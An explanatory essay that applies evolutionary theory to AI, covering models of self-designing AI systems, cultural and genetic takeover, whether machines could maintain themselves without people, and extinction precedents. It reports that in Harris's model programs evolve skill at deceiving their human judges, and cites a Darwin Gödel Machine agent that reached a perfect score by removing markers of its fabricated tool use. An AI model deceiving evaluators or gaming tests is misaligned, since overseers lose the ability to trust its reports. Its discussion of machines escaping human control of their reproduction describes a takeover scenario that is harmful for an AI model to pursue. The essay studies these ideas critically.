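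The psychologist Donald Campbell answered the objection by arguing that designers are blind too, because anyone who goes beyond existing knowledge has to guess. Gary Cziko, who defended Campbell's view, compared research to feeling for a light switch in a dark room. Touching the wall with the switch narrows the search, but you still have to grope for it. Tyler calls this an abuse of the word "blind", since nobody would call astronomers blind for being unable to see the far side of the Moon.

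He is right about the word, but Campbell's observation doesn't depend on it. Designers who could foresee everything would build only the best model, so there would be no variation and the selection term would be zero. Real designers build several models and compare them because they can't tell in advance which will work best. In a talk on search methods, Tyler himself predicts that intelligent machines will largely abandon random mutation, but he expects them to keep testing their designs.

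### Programs that design their successors

Engineers may eventually leave the designing to AI systems. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, asks whether the fitness of such systems would rise, starting from a result that biologists call Fisher's fundamental theorem. If we put fitness itself into the Price equation as the characteristic *z*, and offspring are exact copies, average fitness rises in each generation by

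variance of fitness / average fitness.

In the example, models A and B leave 1 and 3 successors, so the average is 2 and the variance is 1. If each successor leaves as many successors as its parent did, average fitness rises by the variance divided by the average, which is 0.5, to 2.5. A variance can't be negative, so without mutation, average fitness never falls.

Mutation removes the guarantee, because most mutations in living things reduce fitness, and their effect eventually balances that of selection. Harris argues that AI systems would be much further from Fisher's conditions, because a program might design a successor that has little in common with itself. He therefore replaces small, reversible mutations with an endless tree of programs, in which each program can lead to various successors with fixed probabilities and no path returns to an earlier program. The programs determine these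 probabilities, but people determine fitness by deciding how much computing power to give each program's descendants. The programs in the model are thus domesticated, even though they design their own successors.

Under these assumptions, fitness need not rise. If every program can design only one successor, and each successor is a little less fit than its parent, fitness can fall towards zero. This can happen even though people control the rewards, because they never have a better program to reward.

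A program's long-term success depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent, the average factor by which its line of descendants multiplies per generation over the very long run. Suppose program X has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program Y has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, X has three descendants and Y has one. After ten, X still has three and Y has 512. X's exponent is 1 and Y's is 2, so Y's line takes over even though X had the higher fitness at the start.

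Fitness rises reliably if the programs also copy themselves. Harris considers two conditions, both of which use a fixed probability, η:

- Under **η-preservation**, every program has at least this probability of producing a successor as fit as itself or fitter. If η is 10 per cent, the long-run average growth factor is at least 10 per cent of the highest fitness that any program in the tree can reach. Average fitness can still swing up and down.
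- Under **η-locking**, every program has at least this probability of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. If fitness has an upper limit, the population's average then converges on the highest value that it can reach.

Locking works because a good program can't be lost. Even if all its other successors fail, its locked copies keep multiplying until they outgrow everything less fit. This is close to Yudkowsky's requirement for faithful copying, although Harris proves only that locking is sufficient, not necessary. In the long run, nearly the whole population consists of locked copies, which no longer design anything new.

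The guarantee fails if fitness has no upper limit. A new program might be so successful that its successors far outnumber all the earlier locked copies, even though most of those successors are useless. If this keeps happening and η is 10 per cent, programs with zero fitness can repeatedly make up almost 90 per cent of the population, even as average fitness reaches ever higher values.

Fitness also doesn't have to match what people want. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of their real ability and their skill at deceiving the people who judge them, where the two evolve independently. He proves that both rise to their maximum if there is locking and fitness has an upper limit. He suggests basing reproduction on automated tests instead. Programs might still exploit these tests, but the tests wouldn't specifically reward deceiving people.

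This is a first model, and Harris acknowledges its limits. The programs don't communicate, form alliances or respond to what people do. They also can't merge or reuse parts of older systems, although developers on Hugging Face already merge models. The result about deception is a persuasive warning about what to reward, but it doesn't estimate how likely deception is.

### Comparing selection, learning and search

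In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask how much faster a population adapts when its members direct their own improvement. They trace the idea to a 1991 essay in which Farmer and Belin expected that control over the evolution of artificial organisms would pass from people to the organisms themselves.

In their model, each individual takes one of two actions, and in any generation only one action succeeds. Imagine seeds that sprout either early or late, in a place where frost kills all the early ones in some years and drought kills all the late ones in others. If a fraction *p* of years favour early sprouting, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when the same fraction of its seeds sprout early. A lineage in which the fraction is *f* instead loses

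*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

in expected logarithmic growth per generation. If the climate changes so that *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.6, a lineage still at 0.4 loses 0.081, which means that it grows about 8 per cent less per generation than it could.

Lo and Zhao start with one individual in 10,000 already suited to the new conditions and compare three ways for the population to adapt:

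- In **Darwinian** evolution, behaviour within each lineage stays fixed, and the suited lineage spreads by natural selection.
- In **Lamarckian** evolution, the unsuited lineage also learns. In the main example, it closes 10 per cent of its remaining gap in each generation and passes on the improvement.
- In **agent-directed** evolution, the unsuited lineage also searches before it learns. It produces one or more variants, each of which closes a random share of the gap, up to half, and an evaluator keeps the best.

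In simulations, the Darwinian population took about 145 generations to reduce the loss by 99 per cent. The Lamarckian population took 22, and the agent-directed population took 6.2 with one variant per generation or 3.9 with ten.

Selection operates in all three cases, but learning weakens it. As the unsuited lineage improves, the two lineages become more alike and the suited one loses its advantage. In the Price equation, the transmission term replaces the selection term as the main source of change. Slow learning can even be harmful in the long run. In this example, if the unsuited lineage closed less than about 7.8 per cent of its gap per generation, the Lamarckian population would eventually adapt more slowly than the Darwinian one, because learning would weaken selection by more than it contributed to adaptation.

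The size of the differences depends heavily on the assumptions. Every variant moves in the right direction, so the model assumes the foresight that Campbell denied to designers. The model also has no mutations, so the Darwinian population relies entirely on the few individuals that already suit the new conditions. Adaptation takes roughly 28 generations longer for each tenfold cut in their starting number, and it never happens without them. The figures show how much reliable foresight would help, but they are not evidence that AI systems have it.

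Lo and Zhao also examine mistaken foresight. If the evaluator has the wrong target, the searching lineage approaches that target just as quickly, and producing more variants only gets it there sooner. In their example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent achieved a perfect score by removing the markers that showed when it had made up its use of tools.

In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the error because the suited lineage still leaves more offspring, but this can be very slow. If the evaluator aims for 0.55 instead of 0.6, the suited lineage grows only about 0.5 per cent faster per generation than its rival. Starting from one in 10,000, it would need roughly 1,800 generations to reach half of the population.

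Selection is a remedy in Lo and Zhao's model but a danger in Harris's, because human error enters at different points. Harris's evaluators misjudge which programs should reproduce, so the error is in the selection term. In Lo and Zhao's model, a faulty evaluator misdirects search and learning, but real success still determines how many offspring each lineage leaves. The error is therefore in the transmission term, and selection can correct it. If a company used the same faulty test to guide training and to decide which models to copy, it would make both errors, and selection would reinforce the mistake.

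## Genetic takeover: when one hereditary material replaces another

If machines replaced people, both heritable information and the material that carries it would change. People who see this as a continuation of evolution can point to a possible precedent. In *Genetic Takeover* (1982), the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith argued that life began with a different hereditary material and later switched to nucleic acids. If he was right, a line of descent can survive a change of material.

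### Cairns-Smith's theory

Nucleic acids are complicated molecules that seem unlikely to form without living things to make them, so the first organisms may have used something simpler. The difficulty is how their descendants could have switched. The Origin of Life explains that the old genes apparently had to stay readable throughout, because an organism that can't read its genes dies. That seemed to allow only small modifications of the original material. Cairns-Smith's answer was that the new material could begin as a product of the old one:

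1. Organisms with one hereditary material, G1, make another substance, G2, that is useful for some other reason. It might stiffen their outer walls, for example.
2. G2 begins to act as a template for copies of itself, and parents pass it on, so differences in G2 become heritable. The organisms don't yet need G2 to survive, so most copying errors do little harm and it can vary freely.
3. Some variants of G2 do the work of G1 better than G1 does. Selection favours organisms with these variants, and G2 acquires one function after another.
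4. Eventually G1 has nothing left to do. Organisms that stop making it lose nothing, and it disappears.

The organisms have working genes at every step. The essay compares G1 to a booster rocket, which a spacecraft needs to leave the atmosphere and then discards.

Cairns-Smith proposed that G1 was clay. Clay crystals grow in layers, and *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* describes his idea that imperfections in a crystal could store information, which each new layer would copy. When a crystal breaks, every piece carries the pattern and can go on growing. A pattern that makes crystals break into more pieces could therefore become more common. In the hypothesis, according to *Theoretical perspective on synthetic man‐made life*, such crystals were the first things on which natural selection acted. Organic molecules that formed on their surfaces later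 replaced the clay as the hereditary material.

### The evidence for clay genes

Four decades after the book, clay genes still lack experimental support. *Setting the geological scene for the origin of life*, a 2023 review, notes that Cairns-Smith worked out each step in detail but that experiments have not backed up the sequence. One group published data that seemed to confirm it, but nobody could replicate the results.

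There is much better evidence that clay helped organic molecules to form. *Clays and the Origin of Life* reviews experiments in which clay minerals hold organic molecules on their surfaces and help them link into chains. In one experiment, researchers attached chains of ten RNA units to a clay called montmorillonite and repeatedly added more units. After 14 rounds, most chains had between 20 and 40 units, and some had more than 50. But helping RNA to form wouldn't make clay its genetic ancestor. To support Cairns-Smith's hypothesis, an experiment would have to show that a pattern in one crystal passes to new crystals and affects how many of them form.

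### From RNA to DNA

The later replacement of RNA by DNA has much stronger support. RNA is chemically similar to DNA, and many biologists think early organisms used it both to store information and to speed up chemical reactions. DNA is more stable, so it can store more information more safely.

Cells make the building blocks of DNA from those of RNA, and *The Case for an Early Biological Origin of DNA* notes that they have no other way to make them from scratch. Three of DNA's four letters match RNA's, and cells make the fourth, T, by adding a small chemical group to a version of RNA's U. *Unique Features and Anti-microbial Targeting of Folate- and Flavin-Dependent Methyltransferases* treats these reactions as clues to how the change from RNA to DNA happened. If organisms had RNA first, it is easier to explain why DNA's building blocks are made from RNA's. *The Possible Crystallization Process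 in the Origin of Bacteria, Archaea, Viruses* proposes an intermediate stage in which DNA still had U in place of T. This hypothesis is speculative, but it shows how gradual the change could have been.

RNA can also pass its information to DNA directly. In *A reverse transcriptase ribozyme* (2017), Samanta and Joyce found that an RNA molecule evolved in the laboratory to copy RNA could also build DNA on an RNA template, which no RNA molecule had been shown to do before. Each letter on the template determines its partner in the copy, so the RNA sequence GAUUC produces the DNA sequence CTAAG. Copying CTAAG into DNA then gives GATTC, the original sequence with T in place of U.

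The longest products had only 32 DNA units, far too few for a genome. The experiment shows that the step is possible, not that early life took it. In their commentary *Transitioning to DNA genomes in an RNA world* (2017), Cojocaru and Unrau still consider the result important for understanding how DNA genomes evolved.

How early organisms got the building blocks of DNA is still a puzzle. Proteins now carry out the reaction that turns RNA units into DNA units. Lundin, Berggren and colleagues (2015), in *The Origin and Evolution of Ribonucleotide Reduction*, explain that this reaction is chemically demanding and that biochemists doubt RNA alone could have carried it out. Perhaps early organisms used an easier reaction and later abandoned it, but Lundin and colleagues explore the possibility that proteins already existed, in which case organisms had both RNA and proteins before any of them had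 DNA.

### Was it a takeover or an upgrade?

Replacing RNA with DNA might seem too small a change to call a takeover, because the two molecules are so alike and the genetic information may have stayed the same. The term could be defended on the grounds that what genes do matters more than their chemistry. An RNA molecule could do a job in the cell itself, whereas most genes today are stored instructions for making proteins. That is a larger change than swapping one nucleic acid for another, but it is a change in how genes produce a body. It is clearer to call it a *phenotypic takeover* and to keep "genetic takeover" for the replacement of the hereditary material. If proteins came before DNA, the two changes happened at different times.

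By this definition, the change from RNA to DNA was a genetic takeover. It was also an upgrade, because the old information could survive it. But it never reached Cairns-Smith's final step. DNA replaced RNA as the main store of information, yet cells still need RNA to make proteins, and influenza viruses still have RNA genomes. A new hereditary material can therefore depend on the old one for billions of years.

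The cases differ in what happens to the information, whether the body changes, and where the new material starts:

| Replacement | Is the old information copied across? | Does the body change? | Where does the new material start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay by nucleic acids (hypothetical) | No, at most indirectly | Yes, almost completely | In or on the old organisms |
| RNA by DNA | Probably | Little at first | Inside the old organisms |
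| RNA by proteins as the main working molecules | The hereditary material need not change | Yes | Inside the old organisms |
| People by machines (hypothetical) | Much of culture, but DNA only if someone records it | Yes, completely | Outside human bodies |

### Whether the old information survives

In the clay theory, no mechanism copies the pattern in a crystal into a nucleic acid. *The Origin of Life* argues that some information still passes from clay (G1) to nucleic acid (G2), because G1 builds the surroundings in which G2 evolves. If a clay wall keeps useful chemicals in, the organic wall that replaces it has to do the same. The essay compares this to the *Baldwin effect*, in which behaviour that animals learn in each generation gradually becomes instinct. If every bird in a population has to learn to avoid a poisonous berry, selection favours birds that learn faster, and their descendants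 may eventually avoid the berry without learning.

This meets the test of inheritance used earlier, since a different wall in the parent species could have led to a different wall in its successors. But little information is passed on this way, because the new organisms inherit only a problem and some constraints on its solution, and selection has to find nearly all the details again. The essay goes too far in suggesting that "a significant quantity" of information would be passed on, because it gives no estimate.

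Machines could make the loss much smaller. Another essay from The Origin of Life, on the number of past and future takeovers, notes that evolution would have struggled to produce a device that reads one medium and writes to an entirely different one, whereas engineers now build such devices routinely. A DNA sequencer, for instance, reads a genome into a computer file. According to the essay, later takeovers should therefore become more common and less destructive, and organisms might keep backups or change their storage medium while they are alive.

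In *Holocene extinction and memetic takeover* (2015), Tyler suggests that less would disappear by accident in a slow takeover than in a fast one. He doubts that people could slow machines down much, so he proposes improving people and their companion species fast enough to keep them useful for longer.

### New materials in bodies of their own

Cairns-Smith's G2 arises inside the organisms it changes. The Origin of Life's essay on types of takeover adds a version in which the new material has separate bodies from the start. Its example is the membrane in early life. Crystals need disturbances to break them into new individuals, so a membrane, which protects its contents from disturbance, would have been little use to a crystal organism. Organisms with membranes might have started in the waste that crystal organisms left behind. There is no evidence that this happened, but the example shows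 why a new kind of body can suit one hereditary material and not another.

The existing organisms might tolerate the newcomers because they live somewhere unoccupied or because they are useful. Both reasons would apply to machines. The essay describes the boundary between the two kinds of takeover as vague, since an organism's products extend beyond its skin. A factory is outside its workers' bodies, as a dam is outside a beaver's, but both depend on what their builders do.

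The same essay lists four futures for life on Earth. People and their technology could perish, or people could redesign their own genomes quickly enough to keep up with machines. People could also live in close partnership with machines that gradually replace their genetic material, or in a looser partnership in which something like robot-making companies becomes the dominant form of life. According to the essay, the two partnerships are the most likely. Only the close partnership resembles the original theory, in which the same organisms exchange one hereditary material for another. The list omits a future in which people keep using DNA and keep control of their machines. The essay's argument that DNA is a poor storage medium doesn't rule out this future.

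### Culture as a second system of inheritance

Defenders of the modern version of the argument propose culture as G2. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, uses language to explain why many researchers describe culture as a second system of inheritance. A girl of Japanese descent who grows up in California speaks Californian English, while her cousin in Japan speaks Japanese. Their genes don't explain the difference, and both languages existed long before either girl was born.

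On that view, people have two kinds of fitness. A teacher with no children and 200 pupils who adopt her ideas has zero genetic fitness but high cultural fitness. *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, by El Mouden, André and colleagues, uses the Price equation to define both kinds in the same mathematical terms, and treats culture as "somewhat independent of genes". Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood argue that culture is becoming the main force in human evolution because it solves problems much faster than genetic evolution does, according to a press report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation.

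A technology can solve problems faster than genetic evolution does without replacing genes. Spectacles help short-sighted people within minutes, but those people still inherit their eyes through DNA.

Nettle, who was one of El Mouden's co-authors, later came to doubt that culture is a system of inheritance except as a metaphor or an idealisation. He simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each of whom learned from five singers in the generation before. The songs became simpler in all three versions of the simulation, but for different reasons:

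- In one version, singers with simple songs attracted more pupils, so cultural selection did the work.
- In another, pupils chose their teachers at random but forgot some details and filled the gaps with something more predictable.
- In the last, singers with elaborate songs attracted more pupils, but forgetting had a stronger effect than this preference.

Forgetting can make songs simpler even when selection favours complexity. Suppose the average song has a complexity of 10, and pupils prefer elaborate songs, so the ones they copy average 11. If pupils then lose 2 points through forgetting, the next generation's average is 9.

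This matters for a takeover because G2 has to carry information of its own. If songs are simple because human memory simplifies them, their simplicity comes partly from brains, which DNA helps to build. Computers weaken this objection because they copy every detail of a recorded song, whatever its content, much as a cell copies DNA. Culture is therefore more like a hereditary material in a computer file than in someone's head.

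### Moravec's and Tyler's argument

Moravec made the comparison with Cairns-Smith's theory in *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway* (1989), a paper for a September 1987 workshop on artificial life at Los Alamos. He expected that robots would eventually continue human culture, and build and improve themselves "without us, and without the genes that built us".

Tyler gives more of the history. DNA can store a great deal, but an organism can't easily write new information into it. Brains can store what an animal learns, but for most of their history that information was lost when the animal died. Language and imitation then let humans pass it to other brains. Writing made the copies more durable and accurate, and printing made copying faster. Tyler uses Dawkins's term *memes* for the units of culture, and predicts a memetic takeover when machines can copy them without people.

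Tyler likens the present to the age of the horse and cart, when transport was half animal and half machine. People and computers now do much of their thinking together, and he expects machines to do it alone later, as cars now travel without horses. The comparison illustrates his prediction but gives it little support. Cars were possible because an engine could do everything the horse did for the cart. Tyler's prediction requires machines that can do everything people do for computers, and whether they can is the point in dispute.

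Set against Cairns-Smith's steps, the argument looks like this:

| Step in the theory | Counterpart in the modern argument | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| G1 organisms make G2 | Animals with DNA evolve brains that store what they learn | Yes |
| G2 passes to offspring and varies | People teach one another, and later copy writing and files | Yes |
| G2 takes over functions from G1 | Tools, medicine and machines do work that bodies used to do | Partly |
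| G2 no longer needs G1 | Machines maintain and reproduce themselves without people | No |
| G1 disappears | DNA loses its role in heredity | No |

Tyler expects a phenotypic takeover at the same time. Genes build bodies mainly by specifying proteins, which consist of about twenty kinds of amino acid, and he thinks engineers can do better with a wider choice of materials. The Origin of Life cites the wheel as a simple device that living things hardly ever use, and carbon nanotubes as a material that DNA is poorly suited to making. On this account, the pressure to replace DNA comes more from what other hereditary materials can build than from DNA's faults in storing information.

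Some of those faults have also become less serious. One of the essay's complaints is that sequencing a single human genome took years, but laboratories can now do it in about a day, and gene editing has made DNA easier to alter. Better machines may therefore prolong the use of DNA, at least in living bodies.

### Culture still depends on human bodies

Critics care most about the last "no" entries in the table. Cultural information, like Griesemer's blueprints, does nothing unless something acts on it, and for now that depends on people. Moravec accepted this, writing that culture "still depends utterly on biological human beings".

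Dependence alone doesn't refute the argument, because G2 also depended on G1 at the start of Cairns-Smith's takeover. If G2 could have formed and copied itself alone, Cairns-Smith would not have needed clay to explain its origin. But such dependence doesn't always end. DNA still depends on RNA, and culture could likewise keep growing for as long as there are people, without ever replacing their genes.

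Tyler replies that some copying already bypasses human judgement, since computer viruses spread without anyone's consent. These viruses do copy themselves outside human control, but they still depend on people. A virus that disabled the electricity supply would stop its own copying.

### Whether genes keep culture on a leash

Another difficulty, raised by El Mouden and colleagues, is that selection on genes changes the rules by which people learn. Suppose a new fashion spreads widely but leads its followers to have fewer children. People whose genes make them more sceptical of fashions will then leave more descendants, and over time the population will become harder to persuade. El Mouden and colleagues conclude that culture can't become completely autonomous, and recall Charles Lumsden and Edward O. Wilson's remark that natural selection keeps culture "on a leash".

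The mechanism is plausible but slow. Suppose one person in 1,000 carries a gene for such scepticism, and carriers leave 1 per cent more offspring than others. In the simplest model, with one copy of the gene per person, half the population would carry it after about 694 generations, or more than 17,000 years at 25 years per generation. With a 10 per cent advantage, it would still take about 1,800 years. If machines could replace people within centuries, this kind of selection would be too slow to prevent it.

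Tyler replied on his blog in 2014 that selection against an outcome doesn't make it impossible. Selection presumably favoured dodos that survived, but they still went extinct. Parasites would usually do better if their hosts lived on, but avian malaria and bird pox probably wiped out a substantial part of Hawaii's native birds in the late nineteenth century. A parasite is especially dangerous to one host if it can live in others. Tyler compares this with culture, which becomes more dangerous to people once it can also persist and spread through machines.

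Tyler is right that genes' leash on culture isn't guaranteed to hold. El Mouden and colleagues' argument is also about minds that learn from one another, and selection among human genes can't make a computer more sceptical. But Tyler's examples show only that hosts can die out, not that culture is close to having another host that can keep it going. The birds' parasites already had other birds to live in. Machines still need people, so they can't yet replace them as culture's host.

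### Machines need an industrial ecosystem

The most concrete obstacle is maintenance. An essay on Oxford University Press's blog points out that AI exists only on hardware that people build and maintain. To survive without people, it would need robots to repair that hardware, recycle its materials and mine new ones. These robots would need repairs too, and the whole system would have to adapt as its surroundings changed.

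Copying software doesn't solve this problem. If a data centre starts with 10,000 servers, and each year a tenth of those still working fail and are not replaced, about 3,500 will be left after ten years, 1,200 after twenty and 50 after fifty. The weights on the remaining servers may be perfect copies, but they will be lost when the last server fails. To persist, the machines must replace each machine that wears out, including the mining equipment, chip factories and power stations as well as the computers.

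A single missing part can prevent this. If robots could make everything in their own bodies except one bearing, and people supplied the bearings, there could never be more working robots than bearings. Even if the robots did 99 per cent of the work, they would still count as domesticated rather than feral AI, because people would control their reproduction.

Living things are very good at this kind of maintenance. The Oxford essay notes that DNA uses fewer than 50 atoms to store one bit, and that the biosphere contains vast numbers of molecular machines that repair themselves and back one another up. Chips, however, process information much faster than cells, and computers can exchange it without being slowed by language. These advantages help with thinking, but they don't make a chip factory any easier to build. Moravec himself wrote in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) that computing could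 automate most information work and still leave construction, repair and transport to people.

No single machine would have to make everything. Animals depend on plants because they can't make sugar from sunlight, yet we still say that animals reproduce. A population of specialised machines could share the work in the same way. The objection therefore shows that intelligence alone won't make machines independent, not that independence is impossible. A takeover by software that could copy only itself would end when the hardware people left behind wore out.

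### Gariépy's *The Revolutionary Phenotype*

Jean-François Gariépy, a former neuroscience researcher, proposed a route that avoids the maintenance problem, because people would keep living and working as part of the machines' system. In *The Revolutionary Phenotype* (2018), he calls the passage from RNA to DNA a "phenotypic revolution". In his account, DNA began as part of the phenotype of RNA organisms but later became the genotype, and RNA became part of the phenotype that DNA helps to produce. He warns that gene editing could lead to the same kind of reversal for people.

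Gariépy's test is which side can alter the other's content. Genes can affect culture because they affect the brains that learn and change it. He said that when he wrote the book, no culture had yet chosen which letters of DNA to change in a baby. That changed, or nearly changed, in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. If parents left such choices to computers, Gariépy argues, machines could eventually determine human genomes for their own reproduction, and human bodies would become part of the machines' phenotype.

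*Debunking The Revolutionary Phenotype*, a blog post, objects to Gariépy's account of the original revolution. He asks readers to imagine creatures that "casually decide to fabricate another life form", lose control of it and die out. The post answers that RNA organisms made no such decision. Mutations led some of them to use DNA, and those organisms left more offspring. DNA was a molecule in which some descendants of RNA organisms stored their genes, not an artefact or a rival species with aims of its own.

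This criticism is correct, and it makes the precedent much less striking. The critic also sees no reason why editing genes would lead to machines that reproduce themselves, and an algorithm can indeed choose a baby's genes without copying itself. A commenter defending Gariépy replies that Gariépy never claimed to have found an exception to evolution, and that letting an opaque algorithm choose human genes would still be new and risky. The commenter concedes that the book gives no convincing case that machines would end up enslaving people.

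The critic suggests that nothing has replaced DNA for 3.5 billion years because mutation couldn't produce anything better. Engineers don't face that limit, so DNA's long persistence is weak evidence that it will continue. But this difference also weakens the comparison that Moravec, Tyler and Gariépy all draw. In the change from RNA to DNA, each lasting step presumably spread because the organisms that had it left more descendants. A company buys a robot because it expects to save money, whether or not anyone has more children as a result. A series of such purchases could end with machines that need no people, but the people who paid for each step would not be the ones whose descendants benefited.

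## Extinctions and replacements in Earth's history

Life has rarely changed its hereditary material, but species die out all the time, so those who see machine intelligence as a continuation of evolution can cite many more precedents from extinction. They argue that almost every species that ever lived is extinct, others took their place, and evolution went on, so machines replacing living things would be one more case of the same kind.

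*Excerpt from Ishmael by Daniel Quinn…*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that without the Chicxulub meteorite, dinosaurs might still be the most conscious animals on Earth. The author wonders whether people who try hard to preserve humanity could be preventing a similar step up, but doesn't advocate causing human extinction.

The premise about extinct species is sound. The Conversation's *Will humans go extinct?* says that over 99.9 per cent of all species that have ever lived are extinct, and that most of them left no descendants. But catastrophes caused few of these extinctions. *Forty years later* (Marshall, Reddin and Dunhill, 2023), a review of mass extinctions, reports that marine species typically last a couple of million years. At a constant rate of extinction, about 90 per cent of the species alive at one time would be gone 7.4 million years later. Some of these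 losses are only apparent, because a species can change so much that palaeontologists give its descendants a new name.

A study of the fossil record, reported by SciTechDaily, found that mass extinctions rarely led to a burst of new kinds of species. The premise that other species replaced those that died out therefore needs qualifying. Evolution continued after every disaster, but the disasters may have driven less of it than the post about dinosaurs assumes.

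### The Great Oxidation Event

About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen began to build up in the air. It came from cyanobacteria, microbes that release oxygen when they use sunlight to make food. *What the Solar System Can Teach Us About Rocky Exoplanets* adds that the burial of dead organic matter probably helped the oxygen accumulate. This is an interesting precedent for thinking about machines because one group of organisms changed the planet for all the others.

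The evidence for the rise itself is strong. Older river sediments contain grains of pyrite and uraninite, minerals that break down when exposed to oxygen. According to *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics*, these grains suggest that the air once held less than about one six-thousandth of today's oxygen.

The evidence that the oxygen caused a mass extinction is much weaker. *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen* calls the extinction "one of the most disastrous biological events that our planet has ever known". But it says oxygen rose to roughly today's level, whereas *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* reports about a tenth of that for most of the following period. *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation* describes the evidence of mass extinction among microbes as "scant". It infers that many microbes died from the fact that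 oxygen damages unprotected cells. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many kinds disappeared.

*Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* compared microbes from a modern, sulphur-rich habitat without oxygen with those in water exposed to the air. The oxygen-free community was much more diverse, so oxygen may have cut back many ancient lineages. This evidence is indirect, because a comparison of two present-day habitats can't show what died 2.4 billion years ago. The study also shows that many kinds of microbe still live without oxygen.

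Oxygen may also have done harm by cooling the planet. It helps destroy methane, a strong greenhouse gas, and the first known "snowball Earth", when ice covered most of the planet, dates from about the same time.

### The end-Permian and end-Cretaceous extinctions

The end-Permian extinction, about 252 million years ago, was the worst in the animal fossil record. The end-Cretaceous extinction, 66 million years ago, wiped out all dinosaurs except birds.

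Articles often say that the end-Permian extinction killed up to 96 per cent of marine species. Marshall and colleagues explain that this was the upper limit of an early estimate, and that a more sophisticated one gives 81 per cent, which means that almost five times as many species survived. Researchers cannot count the lost species directly, so they estimate from losses of genera, the groups to which species belong, and those figures also vary. Marshall and colleagues cite losses of between 56 and 69 per cent of marine genera, while *The great catastrophe*, a review of the causes, gives more than 80 per cent. The evidence from land is also mixed, and one study, *No mass extinction for land plants at the Permian–Triassic transition*, concludes that plants there escaped mass extinction.

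*Fifty Thousand Years of Extinction* (Lister, 2011) reports that 75 per cent of species were lost in the end-Cretaceous extinction. The newer method that lowered the end-Permian figure also gives a figure below 75 per cent for the end-Cretaceous.

The main suspected cause of the end-Permian extinction is a huge series of volcanic eruptions in Siberia, which released carbon dioxide and other gases. The oceans warmed, lost oxygen and became more acidic. The marine extinction lasted about 61,000 years, according to *Distributions of extinction times from fossil ages and tree topologies*, but in South Africa's Karoo Basin the crisis among land vertebrates lasted about a million years. Marine ecosystems then took 5 to 8 million years to recover, as *Delayed recovery of non-marine tetrapods after the end-Permian mass extinction* reports. The end-Cretaceous extinction, which most researchers link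 to the Chicxulub impact, was faster.

The survivors didn't cause the disaster in either case. Mammals had lived alongside dinosaurs for a long time, and did well after a meteorite, rather than competition from mammals, had removed most of the dinosaurs. Mammals descend from therapsids, which barely got through the end-Permian extinction. Of 41 therapsid genera known from the Karoo shortly before that extinction, only three have been found as fossils from after it, although others probably survived without leaving any.

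### Large mammals and the spread of people

Over roughly the last 100,000 years, mammoths, ground sloths, giant kangaroos and many other large animals died out. This is the best-documented case of the arrival of a more intelligent species coinciding with the extinction of many others. It wasn't a mass extinction by the usual definition, because it affected mainly large mammals rather than several major groups.

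Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, mapped the loss of mammals weighing at least 10 kilograms, country by country, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. They found that the history of human settlement explained the pattern much better than changes in climate did. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* reports that losses were most severe where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive, and milder in Africa and southern Asia, where large animals had already lived alongside earlier humans.

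The cause of the megafauna extinctions is still disputed for some places, including Australia. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* analysed 659 fossil dates and found no link between the extinctions and a drier or more variable climate. It estimated that the large animals disappeared from the continent as a whole about 13,500 years after people arrived.

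People could still have been to blame despite such a long period of coexistence, because a small excess of deaths over births is enough to cause extinction. If a population of one million shrinks by 0.1 per cent a year, which is too slow for any generation of hunters to notice, only one or two animals are left after 13,500 years.

### Neanderthals

Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after overlapping with modern humans for thousands of years. Researchers still disagree about how much competition, a changing climate, small Neanderthal populations and interbreeding each contributed. Most people with ancestors from outside Africa get roughly 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals.

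We can't tell from that percentage alone whether Neanderthals died out or merged with their neighbours. Suppose 1,000 Neanderthals joined a population of 49,000 modern humans and everyone had the same number of children. Their descendants would have about 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA, even though neither group had outcompeted the other. The same figure could result if a few Neanderthals had children with modern humans and all the others died without descendants.

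More than 2 per cent of the Neanderthal genome survives, because different people have different pieces. If each person had a random 2 per cent, 35 people would together have about half of it. Many people have the same pieces, so the actual total grows more slowly. Neanderthal and modern human DNA were already well over 99 per cent identical, because both came from shared ancestors who lived within the last million years. Nearly all the information in a Neanderthal's genome therefore still exists, mostly because modern humans inherited it from those ancestors too.

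### Comparing these cases with replacement by machines

| Case | Cause | Speed | Did losers and survivors share ancestors? | Did the hereditary material survive? | How much heritable information was lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Oxidation Event | Oxygen from cyanobacteria | Up to about 200 million years for the rise in oxygen | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| End-Permian and end-Cretaceous extinctions | Volcanic eruptions; a meteorite | About 61,000 years at sea; faster | Yes | Yes | A great deal, but a smaller share than of species |
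| Large mammals | Mostly people | Thousands of years | Yes | Yes | A small part of life's total |
| Neanderthals | Disputed | Thousands of years | Yes, very recent ones | Yes, some of it in living people | Very little |
| Replacement of all life by machines (hypothetical) | Competition, attack or human choices | Unknown | No, machines don't descend from cells | No | Everything in DNA that nobody had recorded |

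No one has measured the losses in the last column, and the number of extinct species is a poor guide to them because related species share much of their DNA. For example, if ten related species each have 100 units of heritable information, of which 90 are common to all ten and 10 are unique to that species, they have 190 different units in total. If nine of the species die out, 90 units are lost, or 47 per cent of the total, and the remaining 53 per cent is lost only if the tenth dies out too.

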